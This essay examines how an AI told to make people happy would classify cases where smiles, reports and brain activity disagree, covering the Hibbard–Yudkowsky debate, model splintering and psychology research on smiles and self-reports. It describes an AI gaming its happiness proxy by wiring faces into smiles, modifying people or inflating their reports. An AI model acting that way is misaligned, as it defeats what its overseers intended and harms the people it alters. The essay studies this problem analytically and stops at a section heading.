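# What counts as happiness when smiles, reports and brain activity disagree

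## The case of an AI told to make people happy

Happiness most commonly means a state of mind in which a person feels good, is content with how life is going, or both. Other people can't observe that state directly, so they rely on outward signs, and they learn the word "happy" from cases where several signs occur together. When a child unwraps the present she hoped for, she smiles and says she is happy, and a brain scan would presumably show activity in regions associated with pleasure. The signs agree often enough that people rarely have to ask which of them the word depends on.

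Writers on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) have used happiness as a test case for a problem about goals. Suppose somebody builds a very capable AI and tells it to make people as happy as possible. The AI learned the word "happy" from ordinary cases, in which smiles, reports and brain activity agree. It can now produce each of these without the others, by holding a face in a smile, inducing a person to say the right words, or stimulating the brain. It therefore has to classify cases such as a man who smiles all day but says he is wretched, or a woman who shows and reports no happiness although the pleasure regions of her brain are active. It will then produce as many as it can of whichever cases it counts as happy.

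### Signs, extensions and split cases

To have a concept is, roughly, to understand a word well enough to tell which things it applies to. The set of those things is the concept's extension. For example, the extension of "prime number" includes 7 and 13 but not 9, and a definition fixes it completely. Nobody has a definition of happiness that does this. People instead judge new cases using a skill they learned from old ones.

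Here, a sign is one of three observable marks of happiness: a facial expression (usually a smile), a self-report (saying "I'm happy" or giving a high score in a survey) or pleasure-related brain activity. A split case has at least one of these signs and lacks at least one. The puzzle about the AI is which split cases, if any, the word "happy" applies to. An extrapolation rule is any procedure that answers this for cases unlike the ones a learner started from.

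Even if happiness is a state of mind, it could mean affect, which is how good or bad a person feels, or life satisfaction, which is their judgement of how well their life as a whole is going. A tired new parent can score low on affect and high on life satisfaction in the same week.

Happiness in either form differs from well-being, which is whatever is good for a person. A man on holiday with an undiscovered tumour may be in excellent spirits, and so have a happy state of mind, even though something is going badly for him. A student may be miserable through a year of training and be better off for it. Some philosophers, the hedonists, think that well-being consists only of pleasant experience. But that is a view about what is good for people, and someone can reject it without changing their mind about who is happy.

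The distinction matters because critics of the AI can object to different things. If it drugs everyone into permanent bliss, one critic may say that these people are not really happy, which is a claim about what the word "happy" covers. Another may agree that they are happy but say that they are still badly off. This second critic accepts the AI's understanding of the word and objects only to the choice of happiness as its goal.

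### Hibbard's proposal and the smiley faces

The case goes back to *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001), a magazine column by Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Hibbard expected machines to overtake human intelligence within about a hundred years. He did not trust laws like those Isaac Asimov wrote for his fictional robots to control them, because laws are ambiguous and a superintelligence could search them for loopholes. He wanted to give the machines the right desires instead. Engineers would first build fairly simple machines that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language. They would then build this learned ability permanently into more powerful machines as the source of their rewards, so that behaviour would be strengthened when it led to human happiness and weakened when it led to unhappiness. Hibbard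 called the intended result "unconditional love for all humans".

He saw some of the dangers, warning that a machine that maximised average happiness might learn to let unhappy people die because that would raise the average. He also suggested that the machines should predict and value people's future happiness, along with measures such as health and wealth. But the recogniser at the centre of the scheme detects only signs of happiness.

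Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), objected on a mailing list in May 2003 that a drug he named "euphoride" and quintillions of tiny mechanical mannequins would both satisfy Hibbard's definition, though nobody wants either. He wrote that the scheme would seem to work as long as the AI lacked the power to make them. Hibbard replied on 30 May 2003 that intelligence consists in having a model of the world and of long-term effects, so a truly intelligent mind would come to connect human happiness with family, friends, freedom and a meaningful vocation, and unhappiness with things like drug addiction. He compared it to a baby, who starts by valuing warmth and milk and ends up valuing its mother. He wrote that he loved the sound of happiness in his wife's voice but had never thought of replacing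 her with a doll and a tape recorder.

The drug and the mannequins raise different problems. A person on euphoride has a state of mind, so it makes sense to ask whether that state is happiness, but a mannequin presumably has none. The debate that followed was mostly about the mannequins' successors.

In a 2006 draft of his chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks* (published as Yudkowsky 2008), Yudkowsky asked whether a neural network that had learned to recognise smiling faces would put a tiny picture of a smiley face in the same class. If so, he asked, would a superintelligence that took its values from that network fill the galaxy with molecular smiley faces? Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, called the assumptions contradictory because the AI would have to be clever enough to control a galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley face from a human being. He had written to Yudkowsky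 in an e-mail on 5 June 2006 that by the time anyone can build a superintelligence, its builders will also be able to give it a recogniser that reads faces better than people do.

### Telling things apart and classifying them

Yudkowsky (2006) answered Hibbard's plausible reply a day later, arguing that more intelligence would not help. Filling the galaxy with smiley faces, he argued, looks stupid only in comparison with what the programmers wanted, and the AI does not get to inspect its own code and reject it for failing to capture what they wanted.

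Yudkowsky gave a fuller answer two years later in his 2008 essay *Magical Categories*, which separated two abilities that Hibbard had treated as one. Discriminating between two pictures means noticing that they differ, which any computer can do by comparing the pixels. Classifying a picture means putting it on one side of a boundary, and the picture itself doesn't show where that boundary lies. A superintelligence could easily tell a molecular smiley face from a smiling woman but might still count both as smiles, much as a person can tell a poodle from a wolfhound and call both of them dogs.

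Yudkowsky illustrated this with a story about the US Army, which he could not trace to a source and which may be a legend. Researchers trained a neural network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 50 of trees without tanks. The network then correctly sorted all of another 100 photographs that they had kept back. In the Pentagon's own tests, however, it did no better than chance. The tank photographs had been taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, and the network had learned to recognise the weather. The researchers could not have discovered this error from the photographs and labels alone, because the same set could have been used to train a detector of cloudy days.

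He supports the story with arithmetic. A black-and-white picture 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible pictures. If a concept is any way of marking every possible picture yes or no, there are 2^(2^65,536) concepts. Each labelled example rules out half of those that remain, so a learner with no preference among concepts would have to see every possible picture before only one concept was left. Real learners need far fewer examples because they favour some concepts over others from the start. This inductive bias is not guaranteed to match that of the person who supplied the labels.

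In Yudkowsky's small example, an AI learns from three smiles with the label "yes" and from four frowns, two cats, a boat and a car with the label "no". Later it meets another smile, more frowns and cats, some galaxies, some nanofactories and two molecular smiley faces. One concept that fits the lesson admits only the new smile. Another admits the smiley faces as well and fits the lesson equally well. (The HappyFaces benchmark later turned an ambiguity of this sort into a test for image classifiers.)

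Hibbard had already met a version of this argument in the e-mails, and his best reply is in his message of 15 June 2006. He argued that people agree very widely about how to classify things, which is how they understand one another, so an AI rewarded for agreeing with people will learn to classify as they do. He pointed out that the human consensus is quite clear that a molecular smiley face is not a human. By then he had given up the permanent, built-in recogniser. In a 2004 revision, he had proposed that the AI keep learning what counts as a human and as happiness, with people's agreement as its reward, while a separate process learned how to act on the result.

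Hibbard is right about that, and it makes the smiley face a poor example for anyone who cares about the concept of happiness, because nobody hesitates over it. But in the same message he also allowed that some cases are ambiguous and that the AI would match the consensus only where one exists. Split cases, where smiles, reports and brain activity disagree, are the obvious places to expect no consensus.

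Yudkowsky's essay has an example that fits this gap better than the smiley faces. He imagines showing an AI pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece, then asking it whether switching off Terri Schiavo's life support was murder. Schiavo was an American patient with severe brain damage whose family fought in court over whether to keep her alive. No ancient Greek was in her condition. The considerations that modern people brought to her case played no part in sorting the Greeks into living and dead, so the AI could not learn them from the pictures. On this view, people decide a new borderline case by moral reasoning that they may never have had to do before.

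If people decide this way, an AI cannot get the answer from past labels, or from present consensus until people have done the reasoning. Yudkowsky asserts this more than he shows it. But people agree about some new cases at once, without any visible moral effort. The essay gives no way to tell in advance which cases will be this easy, and he says the deeper solutions are outside its scope.

### A perfect smile detector

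Near the end of the essay, Yudkowsky grants for the sake of argument that the AI's concept covers exactly the human facial expressions Hibbard would call smiles. While the AI is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing people, but once it is strong enough, it can wire a human face into a permanent smile and make copies. He argued similarly that under the 2004 revision, the AI would make vast numbers of whatever it classified as resembling a programmer saying yes.

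The wired face is a much better example than the smiley face because the classifier identifies the smile correctly. Hibbard wanted people to be happy, and a smile was only a sign of that. The AI has found a way to produce the smile without the happiness.

Hibbard eventually accepted something close to this, though he did not credit Yudkowsky. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (2012), he admitted that an AI of his design would modify people to make them easier to satisfy. He cited the AI theorists Marcus Hutter and Daniel Dewey for the general problem and declared the smiley-face argument moot. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), he described the fault as a kind of wireheading, which means producing reward directly, without what normally earns it.

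Hibbard also proposes a fix in the book. He first considers an AI that scores each possible future by having a simulated version of each person in that future rate it between 0 and 1, and then averages the ratings. Such an AI could raise its score by changing people so that they give higher ratings. So he has it instead simulate people as they are when the AI starts work, and lets them explore the future and rate it from outside. This seems to remove the incentive to change people, because the AI's actions can't affect the raters. The raters also no longer have to decide who is happy, only how good a future is. But if a rater sees a future full of people with blank faces and active pleasure regions in their brains, she still has to give it a number, and Hibbard's equations do not specify how she should judge those people's condition.

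In this exchange, Yudkowsky showed that examples alone do not fix the boundary of a concept, and that a clever learner can see every difference between two cases and still draw the line in the wrong place. Hibbard had a good reply for all the cases on which people agree. Neither said much about a real person who has some signs of happiness but not others.

### A label for things that usually go together

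Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, starts from that kind of case. He treats "happiness" as a label for a bundle of correlated features rather than for one fundamental thing. The features include a feeling that life is good, real smiles, saying "I am happy" in surveys, and certain chemicals in the brain. They also include conditions so universal that nobody lists them, such as being a living creature with memories and a continuing identity. He compares the label to the *g* factor in intelligence research, which psychologists define by the correlation between people's scores on different mental tasks.

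Armstrong uses the term "model splintering" for what happens when features that occurred together in the cases used for learning no longer do so in new ones, and the label fits less well. A person with frozen facial muscles can't smile but can certainly be happy. It is less clear whether "happy" applies to a person with anterograde amnesia, who forms no new memories. It is even less clear for a computer program that prints "I am happy" forever, or perhaps clear that the word doesn't apply. Armstrong treats the last two as judgement calls. One can extend the old word to cover them or coin a new one, and he is inclined to extend it to the amnesiac and coin a new one for the program.

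He also describes how an AI might run into this without any exotic technology. Suppose people click a button after each conversation with it, to say whether they are happy or disappointed, and each happy click earns the AI a reward of 1. Later the AI notices that the people who click "happy" nearly always smile as well. Its reward might now stand for the clicks, or the smiles, or some mixture, and as long as the two go together this makes no practical difference. Then some people smile and leave without clicking, while others are bored and click at random. Now the readings call for different behaviour, and the old data can't choose between them. (Armstrong also gives a formula by which the AI could detect that this has happened.)

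A strong AI can also break the link between smiles and good moods itself, by producing smiles some other way, while a weak one has to rely on the existing link. Armstrong thinks changes of this sort call for extra caution. That makes sense, since the signs of happiness were reliable in ordinary cases partly because nobody had the power to fake them on a large scale.

A psychologist uses "happiness" to describe people, while an AI with happiness as its goal uses the word to decide what to bring about. If the psychologist gives the amnesiac's joy a separate name, she changes only her vocabulary, and she can change it back if the new scheme turns out to be clumsy. If the AI draws the same line, it stops trying to increase the amnesiac's joy and is free to sacrifice it for anything it does count as happiness. The damage may be done before anyone notices the mistake. Too wide a label is also dangerous,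 because an AI that counts the printing program as happy could meet its goal very easily by running copies of it.

Armstrong suggests one way to begin. People value happiness as an inner state, so when a person's smile doesn't match what they feel, the AI should follow the feeling. That seems right for smiles, but it helps less when a person's report and brain activity disagree, because both are only evidence of the feeling.

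### The eight combinations

Three signs, each present or absent, make eight combinations. The table simplifies by treating each sign as all-or-nothing, although people can smile faintly or report being "fairly" happy. "No" in the report column means that someone either denies being happy or says nothing.

| Smile | Report | Brain activity | Type of case | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Ordinary happiness | A woman laughs at dinner with old friends and says she is having a lovely time |
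| Yes | Yes | No | Split | A host, bored by his own party, beams and tells the guests how happy he is |
| Yes | No | Yes | Split | A widow laughs with real pleasure at a story about her husband and says she is not happy |
| Yes | No | No | Split | A waiter smiles at every table and tells a colleague that he is miserable |
| No | Yes | Yes | Split | A man with a paralysed face enjoys a concert and says so |
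| No | Yes | No | Split | A patient in low spirits tells the doctor, straight-faced, that she is happy, so that she can go home |
| No | No | Yes | Split | An electrode drives the pleasure regions of a man who lies still and says nothing |
| No | No | No | Ordinary absence of happiness | A man sits alone after bad news and says that he feels awful |

An AI that has learned only from ordinary cases has labels for the top row, where all three signs are present, and the bottom row, where none are. Each of the six rows between them could count as happy or not happy, so 2^6, or 64, different concepts of happiness fit those labels. One counts everyone who smiles, another counts everyone who reports being happy, and another counts everyone with at least two of the three signs. More ordinary examples do not reduce the number, because they all fall in the two rows that already have labels.

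Hibbard's consensus can reduce the number of possible concepts. Nearly everyone would say that the man at the concert is happy and that the waiter is not, and if the AI learns those two answers, 16 concepts remain. The widow and the man with the electrode are harder to settle. The AI will also favour whichever of the rows it counts as happy is easiest to produce, so one wrong answer among the six could matter more than the five right ones.

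## Smiles and reports, and where each fails as a sign

The waiter's smile in the table above doesn't prove that he is happy, because smiling is part of his job. Psychologists have long hoped to find a kind of smile that would be better evidence of happiness. The best-known candidate is the Duchenne smile, named after Guillaume Duchenne, a French neurologist who used electricity to make people's facial muscles contract.

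### The Duchenne smile

A person can smile by contracting only the muscle that pulls up the corners of the lips. In a Duchenne smile, she also contracts the muscle around each eye, which raises her cheeks and wrinkles the skin at the outer corners of her eyes. In an 1862 book quoted in an Association for Psychological Science article on smiles, Duchenne wrote that people can move the mouth muscle at will but that only the "sweet emotions of the soul" move the eye muscle. If he was right, an observer could recognize real pleasure by looking at the eyes, and Hibbard's face-reading machine could have learned a reliable sign of it.

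Ekman, Davidson and Friesen found support for Duchenne in *The Duchenne smile* (1990). They showed people pleasant and unpleasant films, one viewer at a time, while recording their faces and their brains' electrical activity. Unlike other smiles, Duchenne smiles were more common during the pleasant films and went together with reports of positive emotion and a difference in activity between the two sides of the brain. The three signs therefore tended to agree in this study when only Duchenne smiles were counted.

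But people can fake the eye movement too. The British Psychological Society describes an experiment in which Gunnery and her colleagues had 96 students smile into a camera while acting out either real pleasure (at a good exam grade, for example) or fake pleasure (at a disappointing present). Trained coders counted 31% of the smiles as Duchenne smiles when students acted out real pleasure, and 24% when they acted out fake pleasure. All of these smiles were acted, so the experiment shows that many people can move the eye muscle without feeling any particular emotion, but not how often real pleasure moves it.

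Girard, Morency and two colleagues studied real feelings instead. According to Carnegie Mellon University, they gave 136 volunteers tasks designed to amuse, embarrass, frighten or hurt them, and the volunteers rated how strongly they had felt various emotions. Narrowed eyes carried some information about positive feeling, but the amount depended heavily on the situation, and an observer could have got most of it from the rest of the smile.

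In *More What Duchenne Smiles Do, Less What They Express*, Krumhuber and Kappas review the studies that other psychologists had cited in Duchenne's favour and conclude that none clearly supports the idea that Duchenne smiles serve only to indicate felt pleasure. A smile could have several uses and still be decent evidence of pleasure. But an AI that treats the Duchenne smile as happiness itself needs the stricter claim, that the smile has no other use, to be true.

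### Winners who do not smile

Another way to test smiles is to watch people just after something good happens to them. Robert Kraut and Robert Johnston did this, mostly at a bowling alley, for their 1979 paper *Social and emotional messages of smiling*. In one study, covering 166 balls, bowlers rarely smiled while facing the pins, when they could see how well they had done, but often smiled after turning to face their friends.

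Two theories of facial expression disagree about whether happy people tend to smile when they aren't interacting with anyone. On Ekman's theory, a smile expresses happiness, so they should. On Alan Fridlund's theory, people smile to deal with others, for example to greet them, reassure them or invite them to share in a success. Happy people who aren't interacting with anyone then have little reason to smile.

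The field studies mostly favour Fridlund. The table below shows the earlier results collected in *Are smiles a sign of happiness?* (Crivelli, Carrera and Fernández-Dols, 2014). The figures for medallists are the share of time they spent smiling, and the others are the share of observations with a smile.

| People observed | While interacting | While not interacting |
|---|---|---|
| Bowlers (1979) | 42% | 4% |
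| Ice hockey fans (1979) | 27% | 12% |
| Pedestrians on a sunny day (1979) | 62% | 12% |
| Olympic gold medallists (1995) | up to 76% | 10% waiting behind the podium, 3% during the anthem |
| Bowlers after a strike (2003) | 78% | 9% |
| Football fans after a goal (2003) | 70% | 7% |

Some of the medallists later told the researchers how happy they had been at each stage of the ceremony. They reported being about as happy during the anthem and the wait as when they were greeting the crowd. If their memories were accurate, they stayed happy throughout, even when they weren't smiling.

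Matsumoto and Willingham challenged this view with photographs from the Athens Olympics. They found Duchenne smiles on 29 of 40 judo fighters who had just won a gold or bronze medal match, and they argued that the earlier studies had poor methods. Crivelli and colleagues objected that a sports photographer's pictures are not a systematic sample, and presumably a photographer prefers a good smile. So they filmed judo fighters themselves at a Spanish under-23 championship. Only 8 of 55 winners produced a Duchenne smile in the seven seconds after the match, and all 8 did so while gesturing to the audience. Far more opened their mouths or lowered their heads. In a second study, of fighters who won international matches outright with a single throw or hold, 21% produced a Duchenne smile.

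These studies have weaknesses. Seven seconds is not long for someone who is out of breath, and in the Spanish study only 20 of the winners filled in a questionnaire about their feelings. Most of the 55 had won a preliminary round rather than a medal, and only one of those 29 gave a Duchenne smile, compared with four of the 13 who won gold. So the size of the win may have mattered as well as the audience. Still, most of the gold medallists did not smile in this way, and it would be odd to conclude that most of them were not happy.

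### A strong link that is no use for reading faces

Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021), in *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, pooled the research on six emotions, including happiness. The average effect size for an emotion and its expression occurring together was .13 in studies that looked for the full expression, and .23 when partial expressions also counted. The average correlation between the strength of the reported emotion and the strength of the expression was .30 (where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). They concluded that the six emotions do not reliably produce their expected expressions.

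In *Emotions Do Reliably Co-Occur With Predicted Facial Signals*, Witkower, Rule and Tracy (2023) drew the opposite conclusion from the same numbers. They pointed out that the link is as much as one and a half times the size of the average effect in social psychology. They also thought the link would have been even larger if Durán and Fernández-Dols had included some studies they left out of their main analyses, such as those that measured "amusement" instead of happiness.

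It seems to me that both sides can be right, because they are answering different questions.

Suppose that half the people in a crowd are happy and half are smiling. A correlation of .30 between the two would mean that 65 of every 100 happy people are smiling, and so are 35 of every 100 people who aren't happy. A psychologist comparing large groups would consider that difference substantial. Someone who used smiles to judge which individuals were happy would be wrong 35% of the time.

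A good sign of a feeling should appear when the feeling is present and be absent when it isn't. Most studies of faces report only on the first condition. *Faking It Isn't Making It*, a recent review, says that smiling goes with happiness more often than chance would predict but that the relationship is weak and variable, citing a large 2019 review by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues. They argued mainly that faces vary too much with the situation for anyone to infer a person's emotion from the face alone.

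More recent experiments have found different correlations between facial expressions and reported feelings, and there may be no single figure. *Divergence between facial expressions and self-reported emotions* gives a correlation of .43 between facial and reported joy among 148 people watching joyful videos. *Facial obstructions and baseline correction shape affective computing's detection of emotion–behavior relationships* gives a much higher correlation, .87, between the happiness that face-reading software detected and the happiness people reported, but this was in one of two groups. For how pleasant or unpleasant people felt overall, the correlation was also .87 in that group but only .46 in the other.

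Happiness seems to be especially hard to read from faces during conversation. In *Emotional contagion in dyadic online video conferences*, researchers induced joy, anger or sadness in people speaking on video calls. The speakers reported much more joy in the joyful condition than in the angry one, but their faces showed no significant difference in joy. Fridlund's theory would predict something like this, since a person telling an angry story still has a listener to keep on her side.

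Some kinds of good feeling also occur without a smile. *More than just smiling* examined 22 positive emotions and found that only eight had distinctive expressions that included a smile. Interest went with a sideways movement of the head, and admiration with no particular facial behaviour. The Happiness and Well-Being project's guide notes that on some views a person might be happy simply by being tranquil, and an AI that looked for smiles would overlook such a person.

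### Feeling without a smile, and laughter without feeling

People with Möbius syndrome are born with paralysed faces because certain nerves did not develop properly, and many have never smiled. In *Living With Moebius Syndrome* (2010), Kathleen Bogart and David Matsumoto compared 37 adults with the condition and 37 without it. The Möbius group rated their social skills lower, but the two groups did not differ significantly in anxiety, depression or life satisfaction. The sample was small and came through a patients' foundation, so it may have left out people who were doing badly, but the results still make it hard to believe that happiness requires smiling.

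Parkinson's disease often makes the face stiff and blank, which doctors call masking. A man with a masked face may enjoy his granddaughter's visit as much as he ever did, yet she may go home thinking he was bored. The disease can also cause depression, so she has to ask him how he feels rather than assume he is cheerful underneath.

The opposite failure is a smile or laugh with no matching feeling. Some people who have had a stroke or have a disease such as multiple sclerosis suffer from pathological laughter. They burst out laughing at things that aren't funny, sometimes while feeling sad or embarrassed, and can't stop. These patients aren't trying to mislead anyone, and an observer could study their faces for a long time without noticing that the matching feeling is missing. Surgeons have also set off smiles and laughter by stimulating the brain.

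Healthy people do a milder version of this every day. *No smile like another* lists smiles that accompany embarrassment or sadness, and smiles that people put on to meet social expectations. The smiles of the waiter and the bored host in the table are examples.

### Whether an imposed smile changes the feeling

According to the facial feedback hypothesis, smiling itself makes people happier. If that is true, an AI that forced people to smile would produce a little happiness along with the sign of it. In a 1988 experiment, people who held a pen between their teeth, which pushes the mouth into something like a smile, found cartoons funnier than people who held it between their lips. Seventeen laboratories repeated the experiment in 2016 and did not find the effect.

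Nicholas Coles has done much of the research since then. His thesis, *A Meta-Analysis of the Facial Feedback Literature* (2017), describes the effects of facial expressions on feeling as "small and variable". He then organised a much larger test with researchers who believed in the effect and others who doubted it, which he and his colleagues published in 2022. They had 3,878 people in 19 countries pose a smile or a neutral face. Some copied a photograph of a smiling actor, some followed instructions to move particular parts of the face, and some held a pen in their teeth. Copying the photograph and following the instructions both made people report feeling happier, whether or not they were looking at pleasant pictures. The evidence for the pen method was inconclusive.

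A posed smile probably lifts people's mood slightly. But the participants held their smiles voluntarily and for only seconds, and the researchers measured the result by asking them how they felt. Nobody has shown that a smile someone can't stop, such as one produced by wiring the face, would do the same, and patients with pathological laughter often find it distressing.

### Reports of different things

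Most of these studies checked facial expressions against self-reports. This is reasonable, but a self-report can be about affect or life satisfaction, and a report about affect can concern the present or the past.

In a study published in 1996, Donald Redelmeier and Daniel Kahneman used pain rather than pleasure to show how far remembered feeling can differ from present feeling. During a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible tube, 154 patients rated their pain every 60 seconds. The procedures lasted from a few minutes to more than an hour. Afterwards the patients judged the total amount of pain they had felt. These judgements correlated strongly (.67) with the average of the pain at its worst and the pain in the last few minutes, but hardly at all (.03) with the length of the procedure. A patient who had suffered for an hour might therefore remember no more pain than one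 who had suffered for ten minutes.

Redelmeier, Kahneman and Joel Katz later applied this in a randomised trial with 682 patients. For half of them, the doctor prolonged the procedure by leaving the tip of the instrument in place for a short time at the end, which was uncomfortable but less painful than what came before. These patients still rated the whole experience as less unpleasant than the others did, at 4.4 on a ten-point scale against 4.9. They were also somewhat more likely to come back for another colonoscopy.

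The trial is a small, benign example of how an AI could change the way people remember feeling. An AI that aims for people to remember their lives as pleasant has a reason to add mild suffering to the end of severe suffering, but one that aims for them to feel good at each moment does not. Patients were sincere both when they reported how they felt at the time and when they reported how they remembered feeling, so the AI can't use sincerity to choose between the two kinds of report.

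Kahneman preferred the reports people make at the time. Skidelsky explains in *What can we learn from happiness surveys?* that Kahneman proposed asking people how happy they are hour by hour over several weeks and adding up the answers. This avoids errors of memory but is expensive and intrusive, and being asked may itself lower people's mood. Skidelsky quotes John Stuart Mill's warning: "Ask yourself whether you are happy, and you cease to be so."

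### Dimes, weather and marriages

Judgements of life satisfaction are thought to be unreliable for a different reason. Skidelsky repeats the well-known finding that people can become noticeably more satisfied with their whole lives after finding a dime. In a classic 1983 study, Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore telephoned people on sunny and rainy days. People reported being more satisfied with their lives on sunny days, unless the interviewer had first drawn their attention to the weather. The natural interpretation was that people answer a hard question about their lives by consulting their mood, and correct for the mood if they notice where it came from.

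Later work suggests these effects are much smaller. Richard Lucas and Nicole Lawless (2013) examined the answers of more than a million Americans over five years and found no reliable connection between the day's weather and life satisfaction. In 1991, Schwarz and colleagues found that marital satisfaction and life satisfaction had a correlation of .32 when the life question came first and .67 when the marriage question did. Many Labs 2, a project that repeated 28 psychological experiments in dozens of countries, did not reproduce the increase.

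Some of these effects have held up. In 2009 the polling company Gallup stopped asking a random half of its American respondents about politics before asking them to evaluate their lives. The economist Angus Deaton found that the political questions had lowered people's ratings by more than half a point on a 0-to-10 scale. So context can matter a good deal, but the early experiments exaggerated how easily trivial events change how people judge their lives.

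Comparisons between countries show that the choice of question matters even when people answer it well. The World Happiness Report ranks countries by people's answers to the Cantril ladder, in which they imagine a ladder with the best possible life for them at the top and the worst at the bottom, and say which rung they are on. The Happier Lives Institute's *What does happiness mean?* points out that this measures a judgement and not a feeling, and suggests "World Life Satisfaction Report" as a more accurate title.

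Finland came first in every edition of the World Happiness Report from 2018 to 2025. The report ranks countries by how people rate their lives. Gallup also asks people about the day before, including whether they smiled or laughed a lot and whether they felt enjoyment. On those questions, Latin American countries such as Paraguay and Guatemala have often been at or near the top, although they rank dozens of places below Finland on life ratings. An AI designed to make the world more like its happiest country would first need a way to choose between these measures.

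### Whether a sincere report can be wrong

Perhaps each kind of report is beyond correction so long as the AI takes it as an answer to the right question. Skidelsky quotes the psychologist Michael Argyle, who wrote in a 1987 textbook that "if people say they are happy then they are happy." Argyle presumably did not mean to include liars. With that exception, the argument behind his remark seems to be this:

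1. To be happy is to feel happy, and nothing more.
2. If a person believes that she feels happy, then she does feel happy.
3. A person who says sincerely that she is happy believes that she feels happy.
4. Therefore, a person who says sincerely that she is happy is happy.

The conclusion follows, so anyone who rejects it has to reject one of the premises.

The third premise assumes that the speaker and the listener use words in the same way. Skidelsky mentions a worry that English people may come out happier than Poles in surveys only because English speakers use "happy" more freely than Poles use the nearest Polish word. Numbers have the same problem, since one person may rate a feeling 7 that another would rate 9. In these cases the listener gets the wrong idea even though nobody is lying or mistaken about their own feelings.

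Skidelsky mainly disputes the first premise. He thinks that calling someone happy usually describes a lasting tendency to feel and act in certain ways, much as calling someone jealous does. In Pushkin's *Eugene Onegin*, Olga grieves for her dead fiancé but soon recovers her natural cheerfulness. Skidelsky imagines that she has a sister who loved the same man and will mourn him for years. A week after the death, both women feel equally bad, yet he thinks that only the sister is deeply unhappy. He also thinks that Olga would understate her happiness on a questionnaire, because she knows how she feels but people often misjudge their own tendencies.

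Kahneman could reply that the sisters have been equally unhappy so far and that one of them will be unhappier later, which seems to account for the facts without assuming any hidden depth. Even if Skidelsky is right about Olga, his example shows only that people can be wrong about how happy they are in general. Their reports of how they feel at this moment might still be infallible.

His second example raises doubts about present feelings as well. A man on a positive-thinking course repeats that he is getting better every day until he says it spontaneously. He is pleased with his progress and rates his happiness 8 out of 10, but in sober moments he admits that he isn't getting better at all. Skidelsky thinks it at least plausible that this man is not really happy, because his happiness depends on something he doesn't really believe. Many people would say instead that he is happy for a bad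 reason. The example matters for the AI because it could presumably persuade people very effectively in the same way.

The philosopher Daniel Haybron disputes the second premise in *Do We Know How Happy We Are?* (2007). He describes a person who lives with a noisy refrigerator and after a while stops noticing the noise. When the motor cuts out, the person realises that they have a headache and that the noise had been making their day unpleasant all along. If someone had asked them an hour earlier how they felt, they might sincerely have said that they felt fine.

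Haybron thinks moods are particularly easy to miss. A stubbed toe is hard to ignore, but tension or low-level anxiety has no definite location and can last for months, so people come to treat it as normal. They may not realise how anxious they were until they go on holiday. Haybron claims that large mistakes about one's own feelings are a serious possibility that researchers shouldn't assume away, though he doesn't claim to have shown how common they are.

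A defender of Argyle can reply that the noise may have strained the man's body without his experiencing anything unpleasant until he noticed the headache. It is hard to see what observation would decide between this description and Haybron's. Haybron's is more natural, since people do say "I hadn't realised how tense I was". But using that remark to reject the earlier report means trusting a later report made from memory, and the colonoscopy patients showed that such reports are unreliable.

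### Correcting the reports that other measures depend on

The best defence of self-reports gives up the claim that they are infallible. Suppose a scanner shows activity in the pleasure regions of a woman's brain while she says she feels wretched. Before anyone can use the scan to correct her, they need a reason to think that this activity indicates pleasure. If researchers learned that by scanning people and asking them how they felt, the scan is evidence of pleasure only because of reports, and it would be strange to then use it to overrule them.

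Skidelsky makes this point against attempts to prove that surveys measure happiness. People who say they are happy tend to have more electrical activity in the left side of the forebrain, which suggests that their answers are connected with something real. But he writes that this something could be a tendency to answer questionnaires optimistically, rather than happiness.

However, the defence overstates how much depends on words. Parents can tell that a baby is happy long before it can say so. Skidelsky argues that people learn words like "fear" and "happiness" by connecting them with behaviour and circumstances as well as speech, and that none of these automatically outranks the others. If a woman says she is happy but her actions and circumstances suggest otherwise, only the details of her case can show which to trust. The three signs in the AI's lesson don't include circumstances, but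 Skidelsky would presumably want to know whether the man with the electrode has anything to be happy about.

He also explains how a measure can correct the one it came from, using an explanation from Hasok Chang, a historian of science who studied thermometers. People first judged temperature by touch, and they trusted early thermometers because the readings mostly matched what they felt. But after a person has held one hand in hot water and the other in cold, the same bowl of water feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second. The thermometer gives one reading for the bowl, and people rightly trust it over their hands.

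On this account, a brain scan or a set of smiles could show that a particular report was wrong, even if nobody would have trusted the scan without reports. But Chang's history also shows that a new measure can overrule the old one only occasionally. If a thermometer regularly gave low readings in boiling water, people would conclude that it was broken or that it measured something other than temperature.

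In a case Skidelsky describes, two economists ranked American states by life satisfaction, and Louisiana came out high even though Hurricane Katrina had recently devastated it. They checked other data, which agreed, but still advised caution, partly because the people who had stayed might not be typical. Skidelsky thinks they were right to be cautious. He would accept that the hurricane had left people's spirits intact only if someone could also explain how, perhaps by showing that the disaster had brought neighbours together.

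Survey researchers can tolerate occasional mistakes, because errors in both directions partly cancel out when they average over thousands of people. An AI that tries to raise the average can't rely on this. Inflating people's reports is an easy way to raise it, so the AI will tend to produce the errors that averaging was supposed to remove.

The AI may also remove our means of correcting reports. We can occasionally trust a scan over a report because the two agree in most people. If the AI fills the world with people whose brain activity and reports disagree, the two will no longer agree in most people, and someone will have to decide whether their past agreement still shows what the scans mean.

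## Pleasure in the brain and the wireheading cases

Neuroscientists use phrases like "pleasure-related brain activity", the third sign, for several different things, not for a single reading that an AI could take from a scanner. Some brain activity rises and falls with how pleasant an experience is, and neuroscientists say that this activity codes pleasure. Some activity causes pleasure or makes it stronger. Other activity drives an animal or person to pursue a reward, whether or not the reward turns out to be pleasant. For more than thirty years many researchers mistook this drive for pleasure, and the popular picture of wireheading dates from that time.

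### Rats that pressed a lever for current

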